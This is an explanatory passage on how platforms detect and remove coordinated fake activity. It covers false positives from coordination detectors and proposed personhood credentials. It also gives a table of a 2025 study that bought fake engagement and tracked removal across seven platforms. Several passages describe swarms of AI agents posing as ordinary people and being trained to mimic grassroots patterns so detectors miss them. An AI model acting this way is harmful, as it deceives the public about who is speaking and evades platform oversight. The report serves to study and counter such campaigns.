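Not all coordination comes from manipulation, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes. Suppose a council really does plan to close a hospital, and residents agree in a private group to post that evening, copy the same template and link to the same petition. A detector would give them very high scores for text, timing and links, while a careful swarm of AI agents would score much lower.

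Similarity is evidence that accounts are acting together, but not that they are misleading people about who runs them. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to exploit this by training swarms to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements. People whom a campaign has persuaded can also look like part of it. In *TeleTwin*'s simulation, the channels that the detector wrongly flagged included some ordinary ones that had repeated a campaign's story.

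A platform could ask each account with a high score for an anonymous personhood credential, instead of banning it, and stop promoting its posts until it provides one. The residents could pass without giving their names, though those without credentials would need another way to appeal. The swarm's operator would have to pay a person for each account. Far fewer people would have to verify themselves than under a rule for every user, but nobody appears to have tested this approach on a real campaign.

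### How much fake activity platforms remove

The best evidence on removal comes from researchers who buy fake activity and track whether it is removed. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms. They then bought about 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views from commercial dealers, who delivered them through more than 30,000 fake accounts.

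| Platform | Fake activity still online after four weeks | Same measure in 2024 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 62% | 82% |
| YouTube | 56% | 79% | 55% |
| TikTok | 68% or 83% | 100% | 4% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 99% | 96% |
| Facebook | 79% | 93% | 39% |
| Instagram | 84% | 99% | 22% |
| Bluesky | 100% | Not tested | 55% |

The report gives both figures for TikTok, one in its text and one in a table. On either figure, all six platforms tested in both years improved. On average, they removed 50.4% of the fake accounts in 2025, up from 13% in 2024. But removing an account does not always remove its effects. VKontakte, a Russian social network, closed nearly all the accounts but left most of their activity in place, so a post could still look popular after the fake accounts that had promoted it were closed.

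Removal may also come too late, because a false story about the next day's vote only has to stay online until the polls close. Dealers delivered 76.5% of the activity within three days, down from 96% the year before.

These results probably overstate how well platforms would detect a swarm. The researchers bought bulk engagement from accounts that also promoted cryptocurrency scams and other spam. Such accounts leave more traces than an AI agent that has posed as a retired nurse and chatted about roses for months. However, the test used harmless posts, and platforms might look harder at political ones.

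Reports from users helped little. Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed 2.5%. But after the non-profit Democracy Reporting International (DRI) reported 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates in five elections, TikTok removed 78.9% of them. Impersonation is easier to confirm because a moderator can ask the party, whereas an account posing as an admirer may not imitate anyone in particular.

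### Why a platform might tolerate fake accounts

Fake accounts can make a platform look busier, and advertisers pay for activity. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this weakens the platform's incentive to remove them, especially since users often cannot recognise convincing fakes and so cannot leave in protest.

The platforms can also earn money directly from deceivers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements from fake accounts they had bought, and the advertisements received 206,234 views. The company sold this exposure to a fake account, so the operator did not need a swarm to spread the post.

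None of this proves that platforms tolerate fake accounts for profit. When the researchers sent TikTok a sample of their posts, it removed the fake activity on those posts but not on the others. That could mean the company wasn't looking hard enough, or that checking a known post is much easier than finding one among millions. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because X published no enforcement figures during the test and Meta reports removals of fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram.

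Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic and to exclude fake engagement when they rank posts or share revenue. They propose cutting off access to advertising markets or app stores for platforms that break detection rules, but warn that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes. Advertisers also have reason to support the audits, since they may be paying for views by accounts that will never buy anything.
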